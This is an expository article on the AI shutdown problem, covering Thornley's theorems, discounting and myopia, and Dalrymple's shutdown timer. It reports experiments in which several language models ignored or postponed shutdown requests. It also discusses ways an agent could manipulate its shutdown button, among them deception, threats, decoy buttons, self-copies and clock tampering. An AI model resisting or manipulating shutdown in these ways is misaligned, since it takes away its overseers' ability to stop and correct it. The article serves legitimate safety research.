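# Impatient, myopic and finite-horizon agents and the shutdown problem

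## Shutdown incentives and the ways an agent can disregard the future

The shutdown problem in AI safety is the problem of building an artificial agent that people can always switch off and that is still useful while it runs. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that writes software or a robot that moves stock. If an agent can foresee its shutdown and still has something to achieve, it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown. Some proposals try to remove that reason by making the agent give less weight to the future, or no weight to anything beyond some point. Researchers disagree about whether this works and how much less useful it makes the agent.

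Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015 as part of a broader aim they called corrigibility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gave what is now a leading version of it. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The problem would be trivial without the third requirement, since a machine that does nothing meets the other two. Thornley also worries that if the only safe agents are useless, developers may build useful but unsafe ones anyway.

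The second requirement forbids an agent from manipulating the button, either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. "Button manipulation" includes persuading or deceiving the people who control the button, as well as physical interference. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That is reasonable in catastrophic cases but riskier as a general rule, since an agent that prefers to be shut down could misbehave until someone shuts it down.

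### Why unfinished business gives a reason to touch the button

Some systems have no shutdown incentive because they have no information about shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information that people could turn it off and no way to stop them, so its preferences make no difference to whether they can. The shutdown problem arises with agents that have both the information and the means to resist.

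Suppose a robot sorts one parcel a minute and its only goal is to sort as many as it can. A supervisor sits in the control room next to the shutdown button, and the robot thinks there is a one-half chance that she will press it at the end of this minute. The robot could spend the minute wedging the control-room door shut, which would reduce that chance to zero. (Assume that the wedge holds and that there is no later risk of shutdown.) It would sort one parcel fewer this minute, but with 100 more minutes of work ahead, it would gain 50 parcels on average. Wedging the door therefore serves the robot's goal even if it has no fear of death or drive to survive. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

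An agent that maximises expected reward has an incentive to prevent a press of the shutdown button when the expected gain exceeds the reward it gives up in the attempt. The gain is the drop in the probability of a press, multiplied by the difference between the reward the agent expects if it keeps running and the reward it expects if it is off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a similar point formally, that an agent acting optimally will not choose to switch itself off when continuing has strictly higher value. If the agent expects less reward from running than from being off, it has a reason to get the button pressed. For example, a robot that loses a point for every parcel it breaks, and sees a truckload of glassware arriving, does better if someone presses the button.

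Thorstad objects that this reasoning considers one goal at a time. An agent might also care about human wishes, and a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would go badly. Both points are fair, and both would shrink or reverse the difference. But the button is meant for cases where training has gone wrong and the agent has unintended goals, so it would be odd to rely on the agent's good values then.

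Current systems sometimes carry on after an instruction to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions to see how seven recent models would respond. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one software benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers' work. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the model gave the priority of the task as its reason. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

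The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones. The experiment is also more relevant to the first requirement than the second, because a model that simply keeps working has not manipulated anything. Still, the unfinished work in these cases was part of the current task, so a model that cared only about that task would have had the same reason to continue.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

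The usual way to describe how much an agent cares about later results comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Time moves in discrete timesteps. At each one the agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and it may end in shutdown. To compare trajectories, the agent adds up the rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

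G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if two steps later, and about 0.35 if ten steps later.

If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon, because the discounting agent values the endless stream as much as a perfectly patient agent would value that many steps of it. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) starts from a chosen horizon of τ steps and sets γ to 1−1/τ.

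Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. With that fraction at 1%, the horizon is several times longer. The table gives both measures, along with the value to the sorting robot of wedging the door, assuming the parcels never run out.

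| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Gain from wedging the door (cost: 1 parcel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 49.5 |

The robot leaves the door alone at γ = 0.5 and wedges it at γ = 0.9, and its behavior changes at γ = 2/3. This threshold is specific to the example. It would be lower if wedging the door sacrificed less reward or if the supervisor were more determined to shut the robot down.

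Horizons are also measured in steps, so their length in ordinary time depends on how often the agent acts. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), an agent acts every tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives it a horizon of two seconds. If each step took a day, the same γ would give it a horizon of twenty days.

A "discount rate of zero" can describe two opposite kinds of agent, so it is clearer to give the value of γ. In economics, the discount rate is the speed at which value falls with delay, which *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) translates into reinforcement-learning terms as −ln γ. A rate of zero then means γ = 1, and the agent gives next year the same weight as today. But *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online forum post, uses "time discount rate of zero" for agents that will never give up anything now for something later, which means γ = 0.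 The two meanings are easy to confuse because some reinforcement-learning texts, including *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020), call γ itself the discount rate.

### Four designs

People use "myopic" and "short-horizon" loosely for agents that ignore different things, and an argument about one kind of agent often fails for another.

An impatient agent has γ between 0 and 1. It gives later rewards less weight but ignores none of them, so a large enough reward at any distance can still change its choice. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 40,000 a hundred steps away slightly outweighs a reward of 1 now.

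It also matters why the agent discounts. Murphy interprets γ as a belief that the interaction has a probability of 1−γ of ending at the next step, and Tannira and Bettencourt treat such hazards as the most important source of discounting across the fields they compare. If the agent cannot affect the hazard, it makes no difference whether its discounting comes from a belief or a preference. But an agent may be able to affect whether its shutdown button is pressed, and if it discounts only because it expects someone to switch it off, it has an incentive to make that less likely. To help with shutdown, the impatience therefore has to be a preference.

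An agent that is myopic about its action has γ = 0 and ignores everything after its current action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example with two states. An agent that stays in the second state earns a reward of 1 at every step. No action in the first state earns a reward, but moving leads to the second state with probability 0.8. An agent with γ = 0 that starts in the first state has no reason to move, because neither staying nor moving earns an immediate reward. For the same reason, the sorting robot with γ = 0 never wedges the door. How much this restricts the agent depends on what counts as one action, which could be a motor twitch or a ten-page reply.

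An episodically myopic agent ignores everything after the current episode but can be perfectly patient within it. An episode is the stretch of behaviour that is scored together in training, such as one game, one conversation or one warehouse shift. If the robot has a sixty-minute shift and does not discount within it, wedging the door in the first minute is worth 29.5 parcels on average, and wedging remains worthwhile until the last three minutes. This robot therefore blocks the door for nearly the whole shift, even though it is myopic by a common definition.

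A time-bounded agent cares only about what happens before a fixed time, such as five o'clock on Friday. The shutdown timer proposed by the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, is one such design. Before the deadline, the agent weighs outcomes in the same way as an agent that cares only about the current episode. Its behaviour can change as the deadline approaches. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* notes that this is a general feature of agents with a known lifetime.

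An episodic agent may be able to change when its episode ends, because episodes often have no fixed length. As Murphy points out, the length of a conversation with a chatbot depends partly on what the chatbot does. An agent that cares about everything in its episode might therefore gain by making the episode longer. An agent with a Friday deadline cannot make Friday come later. It might tamper with its clock, but that gains it nothing if its goal refers to the real Friday. The deadline must also stay fixed. A robot that always cares about the next sixty minutes never reaches the end of them, so its reason to wedge the door never fades.

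### Myopic training and myopic goals

All four designs describe what an agent cares about, which developers cannot write in directly. They train a system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training is myopic if the scores reflect only short-term results, whereas a trained agent has myopic goals if it in fact cares only about short-term results. *Open Problems with Myopia* draws the same distinction, calling what goes on in the agent "myopic cognition", and holds that myopic training might produce it but does not guarantee it.

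Suppose that developers train two sorting robots and score each at the end of every shift. The first cares only about the current shift. The second cares about the number of parcels it will ever sort, and it works hard today because doing so also raises that total. Their scores are identical, so the scoring doesn't favour either robot. But if the supervisor reached for the shutdown button in the last minute of a shift, the first robot would keep sorting, while the second would try to escape to avoid being shut down.

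The discount factor can describe either the training algorithm or the trained agent's preferences. In training, a γ of 0.99 determines how much credit the algorithm gives an action for later rewards, and Tannira and Bettencourt observe that researchers mostly choose the value for computational convenience. Thornley suggests using it deliberately to try to make an agent impatient, by rewarding early results more than late ones. But his theorems concern the preferences of an agent that has already been trained, and his framework contains no reward function, so a low γ in the training code is at most evidence about how patient the agent is.

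There are four views about these designs. The first is that impatience always reduces either shutdownability or usefulness. The second is that a fixed deadline is enough. The third is that agents should be kept short-sighted, with far-sighted evaluators judging their actions to account for the long term. The fourth is that short-sightedness will break down and the agents will act for the long term. Proponents of these views disagree about how much an agent can gain from button manipulation within a short horizon, what goals training on short episodes instils, and how much useful work needs a patient agent.

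## The view that impatience costs either shutdownability or usefulness

Thornley argues for this view with three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown. Together, the theorems suggest that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal to manipulate its shutdown button, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more. If so, developers who make an agent less patient can make it easier to switch off, but will also make it less useful.

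### When manipulation costs nothing

The First Theorem is about a simplified choice in which the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Trying to prevent a press makes it less likely at the next timestep, and trying to cause one makes it more likely. The choice has no other effects, so manipulating the button doesn't use up time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goal.

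In this situation, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause one. The theorem holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
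- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do at the next timestep in each situation it might reach, and chooses now in the light of that.
- Better Chances: if it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting it.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, it ranks them equally.

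The proof is mostly routine. The agent doesn't mind having manipulated the button, so it values running the same whichever action led there, and likewise for being off. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each outcome, and the agent picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

None of the six conditions is about patience. Backward Induction requires the agent to foresee the next timestep, but the agent could do that and still hardly care about it. Suppose that the sorting robot has γ = 0.01 and needs to put down an empty crate. It can leave the crate by the wall or, just as easily, against the control-room door, where the crate would block the door as effectively as a wedge. After discounting, blocking the door gains the robot only about 0.005 of a parcel, but the robot gives up nothing by doing so, so it blocks the door.

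At γ = 0 the theorem doesn't apply, because the robot doesn't care whether it is running next minute. It has no reason to block the door, but it also has no reason not to, so it might leave the crate there by chance.

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually care whether they keep running. If they rarely did, the First Theorem would matter little. The Second Theorem requires Completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent in a way that the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it. People often violate Completeness. For example, someone choosing between two careers may have no preference, and still have none after one employer offers an extra £10 a month.

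In Thornley's example, an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and find between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to both. In the remaining 30 or more pairs it has a preference, and so a possible reason to manipulate the button.

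### When manipulation has a cost

In practice, manipulating the button usually takes time, energy or computing power, which Thornley calls a resource-preserving reason to leave it alone. Patience matters here because the agent uses the resources now and gets the benefit later. The robot that blocked the door at γ = 0.01 when doing so used no resources would not give up even one parcel to block it. The Third Theorem is about what an agent will give up.

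In the theorem, a number called a utility represents how well the agent achieves its goal at each timestep. For the fact-finding agent, this can be the number of facts it discovers. A trajectory is then a list of these numbers, ending in the word "shutdown" if someone presses the button. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent finds six facts at the first timestep and two at the second, then shuts down at the third.

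Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness reappear as conditions. Under a new condition, Pareto Indifference, the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utilities at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. This allows a list of numbers to represent a whole trajectory.

The last condition is patience. A perfectly patient agent doesn't care about the order of the numbers, so it ranks ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ level with ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. Thornley asks for much less. An agent has Minimal Patience if, in at least one case, it would accept less utility earlier for the sake of more utility later. Formally, there must be some trajectory ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, and some numbers e > 0, k and l, for which the agent would rank these three trajectories in this order, best first:

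1. ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩
2. ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩
3. ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩

Here i is the utility at some earlier timestep and j is the utility at some later one. The bold letters are the sequences of utilities before, between and after them, any of which can be empty. Such an agent will give up e utility early to gain k times as much later, and it will turn down an extra e early if taking it would mean losing l times as much later.

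A fact-finding agent with γ = 0.5 meets this condition. It prefers ⟨4, 8, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩, and ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩. After discounting, these are worth 8, 7.5 and 7. Here e is 1, and k and l are both 3.

The proof introduces one more trajectory, ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩, in which someone presses the button just before the agent would have got j. In the example this is ⟨5, shutdown⟩. Completeness implies that the agent prefers continuing, prefers shutdown or is indifferent.

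Suppose the agent prefers continuing, so that it prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩. Because it is patient, it also prefers ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩. With the numbers above, it prefers ⟨4, 8, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it would give up a fact at the first timestep to avoid shutdown at the second.

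Suppose instead that it prefers shutdown. It ranks ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩ above ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, and because it is patient it ranks ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩ lower still. So it prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩ to ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩. With the same numbers, it prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, and would give up a fact to make sure that it shuts down. (An agent that cared only about finding facts wouldn't have this preference, but one that also disliked something about running might.)

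If the agent is indifferent between continuing and shutdown, both results follow. A patient trade makes continuing better than shutdown, so the agent would give something up to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. The reverse trade makes continuing worse, so the agent would give something up to get the button pressed.

That establishes the result for a single case, but an agent that traded the present for the future only once would be nearly useless. Thornley therefore argues that a useful agent must satisfy the patience condition for many different values of **a**, i, **b**, j, **c**, e, k and l. In each case, the agent is willing to give something up either to prevent or to cause a press. More patient agents will give up more. For a later gain of 100 facts, an agent that requires a twofold return will give up at most 50 facts, while a more patient agent that requires a return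 of only 1.25 will give up to 80.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with a fact-finding agent that regards a timestep with no discoveries as no better or worse than having already shut down. He thinks that to exceed even a low standard of usefulness, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second timestep to finding 50 at the first. (An agent with γ = 0.5 only just passes this test.) Then:

1. It prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩.
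2. It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩.
3. So it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

If someone were about to press the button, this agent would give up all 50 facts it could find now in order to stay on and find 101 later.

The theorem adds little to the intuitive thought that an agent willing to invest in its future will also invest in having one. Its main use is as a list of things to change. To be sure that an agent won't pay to manipulate the button, developers must make it violate at least one of the conditions, and patience is one of them. (Thornley's own preferred solution is to drop Completeness.)

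Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have a related result that explicitly involves the discount factor, γ. As Thorstad explains it, a trained agent reaches a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Given any set of rewards that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to makes carrying on better, provided that γ is high enough. If the agent is equally likely to have learned the original rewards or the swapped ones, and there are many such states, it will probably avoid shutdown.

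Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models carry lessons from training into new situations. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. This is a good reason to doubt that trained agents will usually avoid shutdown. It doesn't affect the link between patience and avoiding shutdown, since an agent that discounts steeply has less reason to try to reach a rewarding state several steps away.

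### Thornley's verdict on impatient agents

Thornley considers it promising to train impatient agents by giving them less reward for later results. But he holds that every degree of impatience will make an agent less shutdownable or less useful. An agent with Minimal Patience may be barely useful, and in some cases it is still willing to accept a loss to manipulate the shutdown button. Making the agent more useful requires more patience, which makes it willing to accept larger losses. Thornley thinks the key question is whether people can ensure that manipulating the button always requires a larger loss than the agent would accept.

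Thornley doesn't expect agents that lack even Minimal Patience to be very useful. They would maximise utility at the next timestep and ignore everything after it. Since each action begins a new timestep, an agent that acts often would plan only a very short way ahead, and he expects it would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". This argument is less convincing if a single action can consist of writing a whole report.

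However, an agent can lack Minimal Patience without having γ = 0. For example, an agent might consider the future only to break ties between options that are equally good now. It would never give up anything now for something later, so it would lack Minimal Patience. But if manipulating the button required giving up nothing now, the agent would choose based on the future, and by the First Theorem it would manipulate the button.

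The idea that usefulness and shutdownability conflict has spread beyond decision theory. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, says the theorems expose a trade-off: the properties that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. The word "can" is accurate, because the Third Theorem shows less than the term "trade-off" might suggest.

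One gap is that the later gain may have to be enormous. An agent has Minimal Patience even if it would give up one fact today only for more than a million tomorrow. The theorem implies that this agent would give up one fact to avoid shutdown if more than a million facts lay ahead, but that situation might never arise. So the step from "in some cases" to "often" relies on Thornley's claim about how patient a useful agent must be, which the proof doesn't establish.

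The theorem also leaves open whether the agent would give something up to prevent a press or to cause one. The difference matters because people can still switch off an agent that wants to be switched off, even if it is a nuisance in the meantime. Many ordinary goals remove the ambiguity. If an agent cares only about a count of parcels or facts, running can never be worse for it than being off, so the danger is that it will give something up to prevent shutdown.

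An agent's ranking of trajectories also doesn't settle which actions it will choose. The proof compares one certain outcome with another, whereas a real attempt to prevent a press might fail. If the fact-finding agent is perfectly patient but its attempt has only a 40% chance of success, trying would mean giving up 50 facts to gain 40.4 on average, so it would do better to leave the button alone. The theorem also gives only the most that an agent would sacrifice to manipulate the button, not how much it would have to sacrifice in practice.

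For this reason, Thornley's claim that every degree of impatience does some harm is too strong if "shutdownable" describes what the agent does. Suppose that an agent would give up at most three parcels to stay on, but staying on requires giving up at least ten. It leaves the button alone just as reliably as an agent that would give up none. Making it more patient doesn't reduce safety until it becomes willing to give up ten.

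However, the agent can choose the quickest method of manipulation. Wedging a door might take a minute, but Thornley's examples of manipulation also include a misleading argument, a promise and a threat, each of which might take only a sentence. A more capable agent will probably know more methods, including some quicker ones. Developers would need to find and block all the quick methods to guarantee that manipulation takes a long time.

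In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests ways for people to make agents lose more by resisting shutdown. People could make resistance use up more resources, or pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist. He proposes these measures for agents that almost any loss would deter, because they have no preference about how long they run. An impatient agent has such a preference, so the loss must exceed what it expects to gain by resisting.

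Threats of later punishment would also work badly on an impatient agent, because it discounts the punishment too. To deter manipulation, a penalty has to arrive at the moment of manipulation. At γ = 0.5, losing ten parcels five timesteps from now matters to the sorting robot about as much as losing a third of a parcel now.

### Agents that object to manipulating the button

An agent could face such a disadvantage if it disliked manipulating the button. The First Theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the button, but Thorstad argues that an agent which cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when its owner tells it to because it would then rather obey. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running,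 but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the First Theorem's setting, at which a person can request shutdown, so that the request becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that cares about human preferences may then care whether it complied with the request or resisted it, even if everything afterwards is identical. Such an agent violates the indifference condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

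Even an agent that satisfies the condition might comply, since the request is evidence against carrying on. According to the theorem, the agent would then try to cause shutdown.

The objection to the indifference condition affects the Third Theorem too. If the agent's utilities don't include its dislike of disobeying, the agent violates Pareto Indifference, since it can prefer one of two trajectories with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown. If they do include it, manipulation lowers the agent's utility at that timestep. The theorem still holds, and the dislike counts as part of the utility the agent gives up by manipulating. Either way, whether the agent manipulates depends on whether the dislike outweighs the benefit of staying on.

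Thornley considered this kind of agent and gave two reasons not to rely on it. One is that its dislike of manipulating the button may be too narrow. Developers might penalise an agent whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, until it reliably lets people through. The agent may have learned to dislike manipulating the button in general, or only to dislike blocking people's paths. In the second case, it could still hide its bad behaviour, build a decoy button, recruit other agents to guard the real one, or create versions of itself that ignore the button.

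Developers could penalise each of these too, but they would have the same doubt about any method they hadn't thought of. Button manipulation is also a hard concept to learn from examples, because it depends on what people want. Thornley points out in the later paper that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, while avoiding it by satisfying the user does not.

The other reason is that the dislike may be too weak. It might hold throughout training but be outweighed when the agent finds a chance to achieve its goal on a scale it has never encountered. Thornley adds that nobody understands AI systems well enough to measure how strong or general such a dislike is. Both problems are worse for patient agents because, by the Third Theorem, they will sacrifice more to find a method that training didn't cover and to override their own reluctance.

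Thorstad replies that developers need to train this particular dislike only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. Thornley defends only the much weaker assumption that agents won't always do what people want. Thorstad's dog, for example, doesn't always do what he wants but doesn't endanger his life.

Part of this disagreement comes from a difference in standards. Thorstad asks whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and even a modest concern for people might be enough to keep them from resisting. Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't manipulate the button in any likely circumstances, including ordinary ones where little is at stake and the agent has more reason to think it knows better. A modest concern for people gives much less assurance in those ordinary cases.

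An experiment that Thorstad describes gives each of them some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three 2025 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Separately, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

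These results fit Thorstad's view that people's requests can change what an agent does. They also show that whether an agent complies can depend heavily on the wording, and an agent that complies only when a request is clear enough falls short of what Thornley wants. But the models were following instructions in a prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about how far a trained dislike of manipulation would extend.

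Impatience and a trained dislike could work together. The agent feels the dislike when it acts, so it discounts the benefit of staying on but not the dislike. If wedging the door had no other downside, a dislike equivalent to losing one parcel would stop the sorting robot from doing it at γ = 0.5, where wedging gains half a parcel, but not at γ = 0.9, where it gains 4.5 parcels. Impatience therefore helps when the dislike is too weak but not when it is too narrow, because at any γ above zero the agent still gains from using a method of staying on that it doesn't mind and that has no downside.

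## The view that a deadline is enough

An impatient agent may still manipulate its shutdown button if the reward is large enough or the method is easy enough. The argument for a deadline is that an agent with nothing to gain after five o'clock has no reason to make sure it is still running at six.

It also has no reason to make sure that it is off. In a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, Dalrymple showed how to give it such a reason, with a design he called a shutdown timer. He presumed the idea wasn't new but thought it deserved to be better known.

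### How the shutdown timer works

The agent's reward comes in two stages:

- For the first τ timesteps, it earns a task reward, which always lies between a minimum m and a maximum M.
- At the next timestep, it gets 0 if it is off and loses C × τ × (M − m) if it is still running. C is a number greater than 1 that the designers choose.

The best and worst possible performances of the task differ by τ × (M − m), so the penalty is C times that difference.

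Dalrymple proves that an optimal agent, meaning one that maximises its expected reward, will shut down by the deadline with probability at least 1 − 1/C. He assumes that at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) shuts down in time with certainty. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the optimal policy has a probability q of still running at the deadline, and that q is greater than 1/C.
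2. This policy earns at most τM from the task and loses q × C × τ × (M − m) on average to the penalty.
3. Since q × C is greater than 1, the average loss is greater than τ × (M − m). The policy's expected total is therefore less than τM − τ(M − m), which is τm.
4. The policy that shuts down with certainty never pays the penalty, and it earns at least τm. (Its reward stays between m and M even if it switches off early.)
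5. So that policy does better than the optimal one, which is impossible.

Suppose the sorting robot has 100 timesteps, receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and has C = 1,000. The penalty is then 100,000, while the total reward for the task is at most 100. By the theorem, the robot shuts down in time with probability at least 99.9%.

The risk will usually be below 0.1%. A 0.1% risk of the penalty loses the robot 100 points on average, so it would accept that risk only if doing so raised its task reward from 0 to 100. To sort one more parcel, it would accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000.

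We can find the robot's best plan by working backwards from the end. Suppose shutting down takes one timestep. At step 100, the robot can shut down and get 0, or sort another parcel and get 1 − 100,000, so it shuts down. At step 99, it can sort a parcel and still shut down in time, so it sorts. The same holds at every earlier step, so the robot sorts 99 parcels and then switches itself off.

Dalrymple points out that reinforcement-learning algorithms can approximate this calculation if they receive the current time as an input. Without that input, an algorithm would have to value an action equally at step 5 and step 99 whenever the warehouse looked the same. But the theorem applies to agents that are optimal for this reward, and he warns that training may produce an agent that, in unfamiliar situations, pursues a goal with no deadline.

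### Why a clock keeps the agent consistent

Theorists often assume exponential discounting, with a constant γ, because any other rule that depends only on the length of a delay can make an agent change its mind as time passes. For example, a robot might always care equally about the next sixty minutes and not at all about anything later. At noon, it would give up ten parcels at half past one for one parcel now. At one o'clock, those ten parcels fall within its sixty minutes and it would pay to get them back, so someone could charge it for both trades.

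A fixed deadline avoids this because the weight of a parcel depends on the date and not on the delay. A robot with a five o'clock deadline gives full weight to a parcel at half past four and none to a parcel at half past five, whether it makes the comparison at noon or at four. Dalrymple writes U(t₀, h) for the value of a history h that starts at time t₀, and allows a different reward function at each moment. Then:

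U(t₀, h₁ followed by h₂) = U(t₀, h₁) + U(t₀ + length of h₁, h₂)

When the agent reaches the end of h₁, it therefore ranks the possible continuations just as it did at the start. It has no reason to rewrite its goal or to restrict what it can do later. Exponential discounting is the special case in which each timestep of delay multiplies the value by γ.

This consistency is also why the agent has no reason to corrupt its clock. Suppose the robot could slow its clock so that it read step 50 at the real deadline. The robot would judge this plan by its present goal, foresee that it would still be sorting at the real deadline, and expect to lose 100,000 points. But training with an accurate clock rewards the robot equally whether it cares about the real time or the clock's reading. If it had learned to care about the reading, it could put off the penalty forever by stopping the clock.

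One proposed safeguard is for the agent to get the time from a space probe launched years in advance. The probe would broadcast the time with a digital signature that the agent could check but not forge. The signature would not stop the agent from blocking the signal and continuing to use the last time it received, so designers would also have to make the agent treat a missing signal as a reason to stop.

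### A timer is not a button

Dalrymple's reward function doesn't refer to anything a person does during the task. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent years on a harder problem, in which a switch determines whether an agent pursues its ordinary goal or the goal of shutting down. By Dalrymple's account, they gave up without finding a version in which the agent neither prevented the switch from being flipped nor caused it to be flipped. The timer replaces the switch with the passage of time, which the agent can't hurry or delay. However, the operators can't bring the deadline forward either.

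Before the deadline, the robot still has the usual reason to stop a supervisor from pressing an ordinary shutdown button. Thornley's Third Theorem also applies, because until the deadline the robot is perfectly patient, which is far more than Minimal Patience requires.

The deadline does limit how much the robot will sacrifice, because it can never gain more by staying on than the remaining task reward, which falls to zero as the deadline approaches. An agent with no deadline might multiply even a tiny chance of shutdown by all the reward it could ever collect, and Dalrymple thinks this could make taking over the world worthwhile. He accepts that a short task can still justify some resistance, and gives the example of a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry.

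The penalty also changes how the robot would resist shutdown. If the button is the only way to switch the robot off, a robot that destroyed it would still be running at the deadline and would lose 100,000 points. So the robot has reason to keep the supervisor away from the button for now, but also to keep the button working. If it can't press the button itself, it also has reason to make sure that she presses it just before the deadline, which breaks Thornley's rule against causing a press. Designers can avoid this by letting the robot switch itself off, but it would then have less reason to preserve the button.

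A commenter objected that the timer had little to do with corrigibility, because the agent doesn't accept correction from anyone. Dalrymple agreed and revised his conclusion to suggest that "bounded optimisation" might be a better name. So a deadline doesn't meet the second requirement of the shutdown problem, though the agent's reasons for violating that requirement end at the deadline.

Short deadlines can give people some of the control that a shutdown button would. Operators could run an agent for an hour, let it stop, inspect its work and decide, while it is still off, whether to start it again. Dalrymple uses this arrangement in the Open Agency Architecture, a larger proposal in which human operators decide whether to renew agents that run for days at a time. Those agents give most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits, which they renew automatically.

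He adds the condition that training must not give one run credit for what the next run achieves. Otherwise an agent could learn to influence the decision to restart it. Even with that condition, the operators get control only at each deadline, and an agent with a limit of several days could do a great deal of harm before the first one.

### Doubts about the time and about shutdown

Real agents can't be certain what time it is. One commenter argued that a time-bounded agent would carry on after its deadline in case its clock was wrong. This is true of an agent that merely ignores everything after the deadline. Such an agent loses nothing by acting as though it has time left, because if the deadline has passed, its actions don't affect anything it cares about, and if it hasn't, the agent can still collect reward.

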